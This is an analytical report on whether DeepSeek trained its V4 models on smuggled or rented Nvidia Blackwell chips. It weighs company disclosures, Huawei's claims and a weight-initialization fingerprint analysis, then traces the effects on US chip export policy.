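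The passage that names both Nvidia and Huawei describes a way to make V4 run faster. V4, like V3, has many experts spread across different chips, and tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek's engineers divided the experts into small groups, so that a chip could work on one group while the data for the next was still arriving. They tested this on both companies' chips and reported that the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delays matter most, such as when generating answers for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is part of training, so this is the closest DeepSeek came to connecting Huawei's chips with training. But it reported only a test of the method and did not say it had used Huawei chips for V4's own reinforcement learning.

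A passage about making training exactly repeatable contains a better clue. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. DeepSeek's engineers fixed the order by giving each "SM" its own space for partial sums. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processing units in its chips. They also mentioned replacing atomicAdd, a function in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

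These changes apply to the backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. A developer needs that step to train a model but not to run a finished one, so DeepSeek was describing, in a public paper, software for training on Nvidia chips. The description doesn't reveal the generation of chip, since Hopper and Blackwell both have SMs, or rule out that DeepSeek did some of the training on other hardware.

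DeepSeek's other documents add little. In the model card for V4-Pro, a summary published with the weights, DeepSeek listed the model's size, number formats and test results and explained how to run it, but did not mention training hardware. DeepSeek's separate technical documentation for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) has an entry for "required hardware", but this is for people who want to run the model and only refers them to the model card.

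### Did DeepSeek say it had trained V4 on Huawei's chips?

DeepSeek did not say in the technical report, the model card or the technical documentation that it had used American chips. It said that it had completed "inference adaptation" on Huawei's Ascend platform, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so this statement did not cover how V4 was made.

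DeepSeek mentioned Huawei again in a footnote about prices, which ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translated. It said that a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. This also concerned running the model. (In August it raised its prices instead, some of them by as much as 1,100%.)

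Huawei said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, according to the Reuters story *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026). An earlier version of the story, carried by The Standard, noted that DeepSeek "did not disclose which processors it used" and quoted Huawei only on running V4, not training it. Quartz (2026) wrote that outsiders did not know how much of the training had used each company's chips.

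Huawei's statement could be true even if the official was right about the Blackwells. DeepSeek might have done the long first stage of training on Nvidia chips and some of the later, shorter rounds on Ascends. It had reportedly tried to do more on Ascends. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, cited by ChinaTalk, attributed V4's lateness partly to DeepSeek's work on moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend. According to an August 2025 report summarised by Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascends for an earlier planned model, R2, even with Huawei engineers on site, and then went back to Nvidia chips for training.

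Some journalists went further than either company. Tom's Hardware wrote at the time of the release that V4 avoided restricted Nvidia hardware "entirely by training on domestic Ascend chips". ChinaTalk said that DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though elsewhere in the same article it called this only probable. Neither outlet quoted DeepSeek as confirming its claim.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from July, could add to the confusion because it is about training V4 on Ascend chips. A different, Huawei-led team did that work, starting from the weights DeepSeek had already released, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek originally trained V4. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the team had published no benchmarks and had not said how long the run took.

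The official had predicted that DeepSeek itself would make the claim, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek arranged for Huawei to make it. DeepSeek had little reason to contradict a partner whose statement made V4 look more Chinese, so one could argue that it let Huawei make the claim for it. But in its release announcement, DeepSeek (2026) asked readers to "rely only on our official accounts" and said that statements from other channels did not reflect its views.

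### What the "technical indicators" could have been

The table lists five things that the official's unexplained "technical indicators" could have meant.

| Possible indicator | What it could reveal | What V4 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in papers | The chips the developer says it used | DeepSeek named no training chip |
| Chip-specific code | The chips its engineers wrote software for | Nvidia code, and descriptions of training software for Nvidia chips |
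| Number formats | Chips that can calculate in those formats | Formats that suit Blackwell but also other chips |
| File metadata | Labels that software attached to the files | No public report of a label naming a chip |
| Patterns in the weights | The kind of chip that produced the starting values | A pattern that matches Blackwell |

DeepSeek published a good deal of chip-specific code, including a version of MegaMoE, its program for overlapping communication and calculation, written for Nvidia's CUDA. Its engineers wrote many other routines in TileLang, a language meant to make software easier to move between different makes of chip. A company that expects to depend on Huawei has a practical reason to want portable software, though a suspicious reader might suspect that DeepSeek used TileLang to avoid leaving Nvidia code behind. DeepSeek also explained in *DeepSeek-V4* that it checked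 TileLang routines against handwritten CUDA versions, which would be odd to include if it wanted to hide its use of Nvidia chips.

The files DeepSeek posted for V4-Pro include folders for running the model and preparing its input, but none for training. This is normal for a published model, so it doesn't suggest that DeepSeek removed anything.

V4's number formats are ambiguous evidence of which chips DeepSeek used. The model's experts use 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell can handle directly and Hopper cannot. But during training DeepSeek converted these to 8-bit numbers before calculating with them, which Hopper can do. The 4-bit format is also open, and Huawei's Ascend 950 supports 4-bit numbers too. ChinaTalk considered DeepSeek's limited access to chips with 4-bit support a handicap and wrote that the company was "stuck using old Hoppers". A blogger it quoted saw the format as preparation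 for Chinese chips. Both followed DeepSeek closely, and neither concluded from the format that it had used Blackwell chips.

The pattern in the weights became public only in November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

The prediction was wrong if the official meant that DeepSeek would remove every sign of American chips, because several remained visible. If the official meant only an explicit statement about training hardware, V4 fits the prediction, though "remove" may still be the wrong word, since nobody has shown that an earlier draft contained such a statement.

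### Why Huawei's early access doesn't show how DeepSeek trained V4

Reuters reported on 25 February that Huawei got a head start over Nvidia and AMD in making V4 run efficiently. Chipmakers receive the model's weights, which are the same numbers whichever chip runs them.

When V4 was released, Huawei announced that its whole range of large Ascend systems supported it. On the same day, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said it had adapted V4-Flash to run on more than eight kinds of chip, including some from the Chinese companies Hygon and Moore Threads, according to EHangzhou. Nobody supposes that DeepSeek trained the model on all of them. Nvidia also offered V4-Pro, and its page for the model gives the same release date as for Hugging Face (NVIDIA, 2026), so any disadvantage to Nvidia from being left out in February seems to have been small.

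Huawei's head start might even count slightly against the idea that DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Ascends. Training a model involves running it, so if DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascends, much of the software needed to run it on them would already have existed. But serving many customers at once requires different tuning, and Huawei could have needed the time for that.

DeepSeek's decision to exclude Nvidia is equally hard to interpret. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reports that the chairman of the House Select Committee on China said in January that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with V3. A company would have good reason to keep Nvidia's engineers at a distance if it held smuggled Blackwells, or if Beijing was pressing it to favour Chinese suppliers.

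### How often do developers leave out their training chips?

Developers often don't disclose which chips they used for a model, so an omission is not suspicious in itself. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of early May 2026. They searched each model's card, any linked paper and any code on GitHub for signs of the chips used. They found none for more than 40% of the models, and found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in their count.

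These figures probably overstate the share of developers who plainly state their training hardware. Ríos and colleagues used software that assigned a model to Nvidia if it found a strong clue, such as a mention of CUDA. By that standard V4 might count as an Nvidia model, even though DeepSeek never said what it had trained V4 on. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can't download, don't disclose more. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say which chips they used for which model.

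In the documents searched for the audit, the Chinese company Zhipu was the only well-known developer that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The researchers write that DeepSeek had not done so in its model cards or technical reports, despite wide reporting that it trained on Ascends. They add that some information of this kind appears only in Chinese-language announcements, so DeepSeek could have disclosed more there.

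But many of the 4,000 models come from small teams that publish little documentation, while DeepSeek wrote a long technical report with a chapter on infrastructure. It is fairer to compare the report with DeepSeek's earlier papers, and that comparison makes the omission conspicuous.

### Does silence count as concealment?

DeepSeek had an unusually strong reason to name its chips. If it had trained V4 on H800s it had bought legally, saying so would have answered the US government's public accusation, though US officials might not have believed it.

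DeepSeek also had reasons to keep quiet that were unrelated to smuggling. China's government had asked AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, and the Chinese press was celebrating V4 as a model for domestic hardware. Announcing that it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips of any generation would have undercut that praise. If DeepSeek had rented Blackwells abroad, which was generally legal, it might have kept quiet to avoid encouraging American lawmakers who wanted to ban the practice. The silence is therefore probably only a little more likely if DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwells than if it had not.

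DeepSeek withheld the most useful fact, the generation of chip it had used. It quite likely did so to avoid trouble, and if so, that was concealment in the ordinary sense. But this was much less than the official had predicted. DeepSeek did not deny using American chips or credit Huawei with the training, and it published V4's weights, which let outsiders look for traces of the hardware.

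## What do V4's published weights show about the chips?

V4's weights contain strong evidence that DeepSeek initialized V4-Flash on Nvidia B200 or B300 chips and V4-Pro on GB200s or GB300s, all of which are Blackwells. Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, published the finding in a report for Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026. Until then, nobody had published technical evidence for the official's claim. The weights make it likely, but not certain, that DeepSeek then trained the models on the same chips. They do not show where the chips were or who owned them.

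### Why the starting values depend on the chip

Before training, developers fill a model's weights with numbers that look random but come from a formula. The formula turns a single number, the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which lets engineers repeat an experiment exactly. In PyTorch, the software most developers use to build and train models, the formula is called Philox.

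A large model has billions of weights, so the chip splits the work of filling them among many threads, or streams of work that run at the same time. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) compares the threads to a team of writers filling a row of boxes. The seed gives each writer a fixed list of numbers. The writers fill one box each, in order, then continue in the same order from the next empty box. With 48 writers, the first one fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40, the first one fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. The lists are the same in both cases, but most of the numbers end up in different boxes.

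The table shows a smaller example, with twelve weights and either four threads or three. The letter identifies the thread and the digit gives the position in that thread's list, so B2 is the second number on thread B's list.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |
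| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |

The first three weights are the same in both rows, and the other nine differ. Anyone who knew the seed could calculate both rows and compare them with the actual weights to tell how many threads had filled those weights.

For a large enough grid of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, which are the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) that DeepSeek mentioned in V4's technical report. Dividing the number of threads by 2,048 therefore gives the number of cores, which differs between Hopper and Blackwell.

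| Chips | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (main data-centre version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

With the same seed, an H800 and a B200 generate the same values for only the first 270,336 weights in a grid. That is less than 0.3% of a grid of 100 million weights.

### How the starting values survive training

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves some almost untouched. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. A token that never appears in the training text contributes nothing to the model's errors, so training tends to change its row very little. Developers often reserve some tokens for later use, and the rows for those tokens can keep their starting values almost exactly.

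Other weights change much more, but Owen quotes DePue as saying they keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. The relationship is too faint to see in any one weight, so DePue had to look for it across a large number of weights.

### How DePue searched for the seed and the chip

DePue did not know which seeds the developers had used, so the search had to find the seed and the number of threads together.

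1. Choose some weights that may still carry traces of their starting values.
2. Take a possible seed and a possible number of threads, and calculate the starting values they would have produced.
3. Compare those values with the published weights.
4. Repeat this for other combinations, about 6 trillion in all, and keep the one that fits best.
5. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that the search did not use.

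The last step guards against accidental fits. Anyone who tries trillions of combinations will find some that fit a set of numbers quite well by chance. Those will almost never fit a new set of weights, whereas the right seed and thread count will.

PyTorch accepts about 18 quintillion seeds, and the search's 6 trillion combinations cover less than a millionth of them. The search probably succeeds as often as it does because engineers tend to pick short, memorable seeds such as 42 or 1234. A developer who chose a long random seed would probably escape detection, so a match is much more informative than the lack of one.

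### What DePue found in V4 and other Chinese models

V4-Flash matched the 148-core layout of the B200 and B300, and V4-Pro matched the 152-core layout of the GB200 and GB300. DePue also found that recent models from three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell layouts. An earlier model from each of those companies had matched Hopper.

| Company | Latest model found to match Hopper | First to match Blackwell | Type of Blackwell |
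|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | B200/B300 for Flash, GB200/GB300 for Pro |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GB200/GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200/B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200/GB300 |

Unemployment Labs counts six Blackwell models because it includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, released in November. That model has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models may come from only five separate starting points.

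The reading for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. But H100s have the same number of cores as H800s, so the reading doesn't show whether American officials were right when they said in June 2025 that DeepSeek also had large numbers of H100s.

The K3 result fits Michael Kratsios's accusation in July that Moonshot had acquired and used GB300s. He made it almost four months before DePue's report, so the report can't have been his source. This slightly strengthens the case for trusting American officials' information about Chinese companies' chips in general, but it isn't direct evidence about the unnamed official's sources on DeepSeek.

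DePue found that the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper rather than Blackwell. He found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, as one would expect if Meituan trained it, as the company says, on specialised AI chips of another kind. These results show that his method does not mistake every new model for a Blackwell one.

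### Could the matches be a coincidence?

The matches are far too strong to be accidental. DePue measured them in sigma, which expresses how far a result is from what chance would typically produce. A result of 5 sigma or more occurs by chance about once in 3.5 million tries. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best accidental match in 6 trillion tries should reach about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious because the standard formula gives a little over 7. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and even the weakest single test DePue reported reached 20 sigma.

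Even a weak correlation can produce sigma values this large if it holds across enough weights. As a rule of thumb, the strength of a match in sigma is the correlation between the predicted and actual values multiplied by the square root of the number of values. A perfect correlation of 1 reaches 49 sigma with 2,401 values. A correlation of 0.01 reaches 49 sigma if it holds across 24 million weights, so a trace that is invisible in any single weight can still be good evidence.

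The layout in V4-Flash is certainly not a fluke, but a high sigma does not rule out a mistake in interpreting it, so DePue also had to show that the layout comes from a Blackwell chip.

DePue did this partly by testing 24 models whose developers had publicly disclosed their hardware. The results matched the disclosures every time. A method that misread one model in ten would have only about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. Models that started on older chips are a less direct test of the Blackwell readings, but DePue also checked Nemotron-3 Ultra, an Nvidia model. Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of that model's training, and the weights matched the 152-core layout, as K3's and V4-Pro's did.

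In the most convincing test, DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on a real B300 chip to recreate V4-Flash's starting values, according to *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the analysis. Of the 469 rows of weights DePue had selected, the B300 reproduced 461 with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those were bit-for-bit identical. An H100 could not reproduce them. The other eight rows may have belonged to tokens that did appear occasionally in the training text.

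Hundreds of identical rows are very hard to explain innocently. DePue also used a GB200 to recreate all 13 surviving rows of K3, but reported no physical test of V4-Pro. The case for V4-Pro therefore rests on the statistical match alone. It is still strong, but not quite as strong as the case for V4-Flash.

### Could DeepSeek have used AMD chips instead?

For V4-Flash, almost certainly not. For V4-Pro, it is possible but unlikely.

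DePue found one other way to produce the Blackwell layouts. AMD's MI300X, an AI chip that also needs a licence for export to China, can be set to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue set up an MI300X this way and got the same layouts, according to Owen.

To tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips, DePue used a calculation that gives very slightly different results on each. The difference should have been visible in 377 of V4-Flash's values. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly. If DeepSeek had used AMD chips, most of the 377 should have matched AMD's result.

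The same test gave no clear answer for V4-Pro or the other four models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. That configuration would also have left about half of each MI300X's 304 processing units idle. This argument is a little weaker for V4-Pro than for a 148-core model, because 152 is exactly half of 304 and someone might conceivably split each chip into two equal parts. But DeepSeek described training software for Nvidia chips in V4's technical report, and there is no sign that it had a large AMD cluster. Even if DeepSeek used AMD chips for V4-Pro, they would have been restricted American hardware, though not the kind the official named.

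### Did DeepSeek also train V4 on Blackwells?

It probably did, but the pattern in the weights comes from the first few minutes of a process that lasts months. A developer can save the starting values as a file, copy them to another cluster and train the model there. Creating those values takes only a few chips, while training a model as large as V4-Pro takes thousands. So the pattern shows only that DeepSeek, or someone working with it, had access to some Blackwells.

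Still, developers usually have no reason to start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. The training program normally sets the starting weights as its first step, on the same chips that do the rest of the work. In all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, the starting values matched those chips. If developers often switched chips after the start, DePue would probably have found at least one mismatch.

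A fingerprint can miss some of the chips used to train a model. Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. Most of its weights match Hopper, because Moonshot built it on an older model, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Someone who checked only the main part would have concluded that Moonshot hadn't used Blackwells for it. The reverse could happen with a model that starts on Blackwells and then moves to other chips.

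DeepSeek is a more plausible candidate for such a move than most companies, given its reported work with Huawei's chips. Later rounds of training adjust existing weights rather than filling them with new random values, so running those rounds on Huawei chips would leave no trace of this kind. DePue's findings are therefore compatible with Huawei's statement that DeepSeek used its chips for some of V4's training. They are hard to reconcile with the claim in some news reports that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Huawei chips, unless it first created the starting values on Nvidia hardware.

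The weights are also undated. DeepSeek released both models in April 2026. DePue assumes V4-Pro's main training run took two to three months, and shorter rounds of training followed it, so DeepSeek probably initialized V4-Pro in 2025 or very early in 2026. That timing fits The Information's December 2025 report that DeepSeek was already using Blackwells to develop its next model.

### How many Blackwells would V4 have needed?

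If DeepSeek did all of V4's main training on Blackwell chips, it probably used a few thousand of them. Unemployment Labs first estimated 1,000 to 1,500 chips for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro, with much wider uncertainty ranges around both.

DePue first estimated the total number of calculations with a standard formula, which multiplies the number of training tokens by the number of weights that handle each token, and then by six. Of those six calculations per weight, two are for making a prediction and four are for working out how to adjust the weight. DePue then divided the total by the number of calculations one chip could do in the time available, assuming that chips run at 35% of their maximum speed.

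V3 provides a check, because DeepSeek disclosed how long its training took. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 trillion trillion calculations. An H800 can do up to about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 346 trillion at 35% of that speed. At the lower rate, the training would take about 2.6 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.664 million. DePue's version of this calculation gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek said it used 2,048.

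The estimates for V4 are much less certain, because DeepSeek didn't say how long the training took or how efficiently it used the chips. DeepSeek did disclose the number of training tokens, according to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, whereas DePue had to estimate that number for other companies' models.

| Model | Assumed length of training | Best estimate of Blackwells | Range |
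|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | Six to eight weeks | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| V4-Pro | Two to three months | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |

The length of the training run alone could account for most of the range. Work that takes 2,250 chips two and a half months would require about 5,600 chips to finish in one month, or about 940 to finish in six.

DePue seems to have raised some of the estimates within days. The best estimates in the 12 November version add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwells. On 16 November, Antipov gave the figures as about 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five training runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. Antipov and Owen noted that DePue had little confidence in the figures.

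The cost estimate is even rougher. DePue assumed about $70,000 per chip, based on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance to use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro would cost $140 million to $175 million. Smuggled chips might cost more, and renting chips for a few months would cost much less.

If DeepSeek trained each model on the type of chip it started on, the two models needed different chips, so their numbers can be added. The original best estimates give a total of 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells, close to the "several thousand" that The Information reported. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because DePue calculated how many Blackwells a company would need to train models of this size in a reasonable time and did not count any chips. The result would be the same if the chips were in Malaysia.

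V4-Pro's size doesn't show that DeepSeek needed new chips either. At the same precision, a Blackwell is about two and a half times as fast as an H800, so the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have trained V4-Pro in roughly half a year. That would have been slow, but the two releases were 16 months apart. The evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells is the pattern in the weights.

### Do the results fit the smuggling story?

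The V4-Flash result fits The Information's story well, since the smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, and B200s and B300s usually come in those.

The chips for V4-Pro would have been harder to move and install, because Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in 72-chip racks. The number of chips in DePue's first estimate for V4-Pro would fill about 28 to 35 of these racks, which need liquid cooling as well as power.

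The Information's report could still be right. Smugglers who prefer small servers may still take racks when a customer wants them, and they can split a rack into trays of four chips each. The loan documents from Shanghai describe a complete GB300 rack inside China. The Information's sources may also have known about only some of DeepSeek's chips.

DeepSeek may instead have rented the racks abroad, which was generally legal. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using the same type of Blackwell in Thailand.

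DeepSeek might even have done both, training V4-Flash on smuggled servers in Inner Mongolia and V4-Pro on rented racks in another country. There is no direct evidence for this, but it would reconcile the two readings with the reported smuggling method. The official would then be right about one V4 model and wrong about where the other was trained. The weights would look the same whether all, some or none of the chips were in Inner Mongolia. But the GB200/GB300 reading makes it somewhat more likely that DeepSeek did at least part of the work outside China.

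### How people responded to the analysis

Technology journalists generally found the analysis convincing. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, published two days later, called the evidence strong and the method "clever yet simple". It also said it was "an open secret in the industry" that Blackwells reach China, "whether physically or virtually". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, had told the news agency AFP much the same shortly before the report came out, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

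Some of the coverage went further than the evidence, partly because of DePue. In the report, DePue wrote that the pattern supports, "without proving", the inference that the companies trained their models on Blackwells, but a post on X in which DePue announced the report claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had "built their newest models" on them. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), a Polish article, quoted the post and called the method something of a revolution, but warned in a heading that the evidence was only circumstantial. That is a fair description of the evidence about training, but the evidence about where V4-Flash started is stronger, since a B300 reproduced hundreds of rows of its weights exactly.

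Emergent, a software company that publishes AI news, wrote that the patterns were "consistent only with" initialization on Blackwells. But in the same article it also described the AMD alternative, which DePue had ruled out for only one of the six models.

Antipov noted that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings by 16 November, and there is no sign of a full replication or a serious rebuttal since then. DePue published the code for the checks, along with samples of the weights. Anyone with access to a B300 should be able to repeat the main test on V4-Flash, because DeepSeek's weights are public and PyTorch is free. A basic error would therefore be fairly easy to expose.

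Readers can check the result for themselves, so they don't have to trust DePue in the way they had to trust the official. This makes DePue's neutrality less of a concern, though a sceptic might question it because DePue used to work at OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek and has accused it of distillation.

Neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia appears to have responded to the analysis. Nvidia might not know which chips DeepSeek used, particularly if DeepSeek bought them through dealers or rented them from a third company. DeepSeek does know, and it could answer the biggest remaining question by saying where it trained V4. If it lawfully rented the Blackwells abroad, a contract or an invoice from the data centre would be strong evidence against the official's accusation.

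## What did the claim change in Washington?

The claim seems to have changed very little. Opponents of chip sales to China treated it as new evidence for a view they already held, and two Republican lawmakers cited it. But the government later approved H200 sales to Chinese companies, left DeepSeek off the Entity List and announced no charge or penalty over DeepSeek's chips. It tightened the export controls in November 2026, but that followed a scandal involving Nvidia and a different company, Megaspeed.

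### What people thought the claim showed

When the official made the allegation, the main dispute was whether to let Chinese companies buy H200s. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who opposed the sales, told Reuters that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" the export controls, so nobody could expect them to obey conditions against using American chips to support the Chinese military.

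This assumes that the companies broke the rules knowingly and that a company willing to break one American rule will break others. If DeepSeek did have smuggled Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, the first assumption is probably true of it, but the official had accused one company and McGuire was talking about several. The second is plausible, although the incentives differ. A company that can't get Blackwells legally has little to lose by buying smuggled ones, whereas a company with a regular supply of H200s could lose it by breaking the conditions. That threat deters companies only if Washington can detect violations, and American inspectors can't easily see what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

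If true, the claim gives good reason to doubt the conditions. It gives less support to McGuire's broader conclusion that exporting "any AI chips" to China is dangerous, because a military project that needed only a few hundred chips could probably use smuggled ones whatever Washington decided about the H200. Refusing to export H200s matters more for work that needs very large numbers of chips.

Saif Khan, who had also worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, drew a different conclusion. He told Reuters that Chinese companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips, and that H200 approvals would be "a lifeline". The claim partly supports this. Smuggled chips carry legal risks and the supply can stop at any time, so DeepSeek would be unlikely to have relied on them if Huawei could have sold it something as good. But one company's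 purchase can't show how large the national shortage was, and DeepSeek might have wanted Blackwells because they were the best available. DeepSeek's statement in April that a lack of high-end computing power was limiting its service is better evidence of a shortage.

The size of Khan's "lifeline" depends on how many H200s Washington allowed. By the measure BIS uses, a B200 has about 2.3 times the performance of an H200, so replacing the 4,000 or so Blackwells that DeepSeek supposedly had would take roughly 9,000 H200s. A licence for that many would have let DeepSeek do the same work legally, though with more machines and electricity.

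David Sacks and Jensen Huang wanted to sell chips to China partly to hold back Huawei. Their argument depends on two premises, that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips and that Huawei would slow down if it lost those customers. The claim strongly supports the first premise, since DeepSeek would have chosen banned Nvidia chips over legal Huawei ones. It counts slightly against the second, because Huawei was working closely with DeepSeek on V4 while DeepSeek was supposedly using thousands of Blackwells, so having Nvidia chips evidently did not end the partnership.

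Khan and Huang both thought Chinese developers wanted American chips. Khan thought the US should use that dependence to hold China back, while Huang thought the US should preserve it by selling China chips. The claim can't settle their disagreement, because it concerns what DeepSeek wanted, not how fast Huawei would improve under either policy.

A ban can still limit how much computing power a company has even when smugglers get around it, which may be a reason to keep it. Several thousand smuggled chips is far fewer than the roughly 36,000 Blackwells that ByteDance reportedly arranged to use in Malaysia.

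### Which actions had a link to the claim?

Only the first action in the table has a documented link to what the official said.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Link to the February claim |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Huizenga raises DeepSeek's chips at a House hearing | Direct: he cited the Reuters story |
| 31 May | BIS confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences | None stated: BIS was answering questions about its rules |
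| 16 June | Reuters reports that DeepSeek's Entity List entry is on hold | None: officials had approved the entry in 2025 |
| July | BIS says it is investigating Chinese firms' access to chips | None stated: this followed the accusations against Moonshot |
| 24 July | The Department of Homeland Security bars civilian agencies from using DeepSeek | None stated: the reported concern was sensitive information |
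| 16 November | BIS restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies | None stated |
| 23 November | The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | None: investigators had been looking at Megaspeed since 2024 |

Huizenga also used the claim in the letter he later wrote with Senator Cotton. Both already had reason to worry about DeepSeek, because Congress was pressing the administration about the company before the official spoke. Nellis (2026) reported in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in January. Moolenaar said Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek had improved models that the Chinese military later used. The House had also passed its bill on remote access six weeks before the official's claim.

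### H200 sales after February

The government did not stop the H200 programme. Sales had apparently not begun when Lutnick testified in April, but by November the Commerce Department had approved sales to some Chinese companies.

In a letter of 12 November, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, described how the sales worked (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The government took its 25% as a tariff when Nvidia brought the chips from Taiwan to the United States for their security review. The Commerce Department then licensed Nvidia to send them on to China. Wyden and Neal called this an unconstitutional export tax disguised as an import tariff.

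Wyden and Neal also wrote that some of the approved buyers had ties to the Chinese government or military, and that some were "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If true, this supports McGuire's argument better than the DeepSeek claim did, because it concerns the H200 conditions directly. But both men oppose the administration, and they were relying on press reports.

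There is no public sign that DeepSeek was among the approved buyers or that the department had refused it a licence, and nobody in the government seems to have said how the Blackwell claim affected that decision. The approvals were the opposite of what McGuire and Khan had recommended.

### The Entity List decision

The committee that approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025 includes officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury. Reuters reported on 16 June 2026, in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, that the committee had also approved the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Such an approval normally leads to a listing, as Stan (2026) explained in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, but the Commerce Department had not published the entries.

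Reuters attributed the delay to the administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. China could retaliate because it controls most of the supply of rare earth minerals that American defence, car and chip companies need. The US had not added to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said the gap showed that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

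BIS did not explain the gap. It said only that it used many tools, including the list, to combat "bad actors".

Several kinds of company had their listings on hold along with DeepSeek. One of Reuters's sources said at least 75 of the Chinese companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed them either. Listing those sellers might have done more against smuggling than listing DeepSeek, because a supplier will already have heard of DeepSeek but may not recognise an obscure dealer.

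### What a listing would have done

The government usually refuses the licences that suppliers need to deal with a listed company. The department never published DeepSeek's entry, so its exact terms are unknown.

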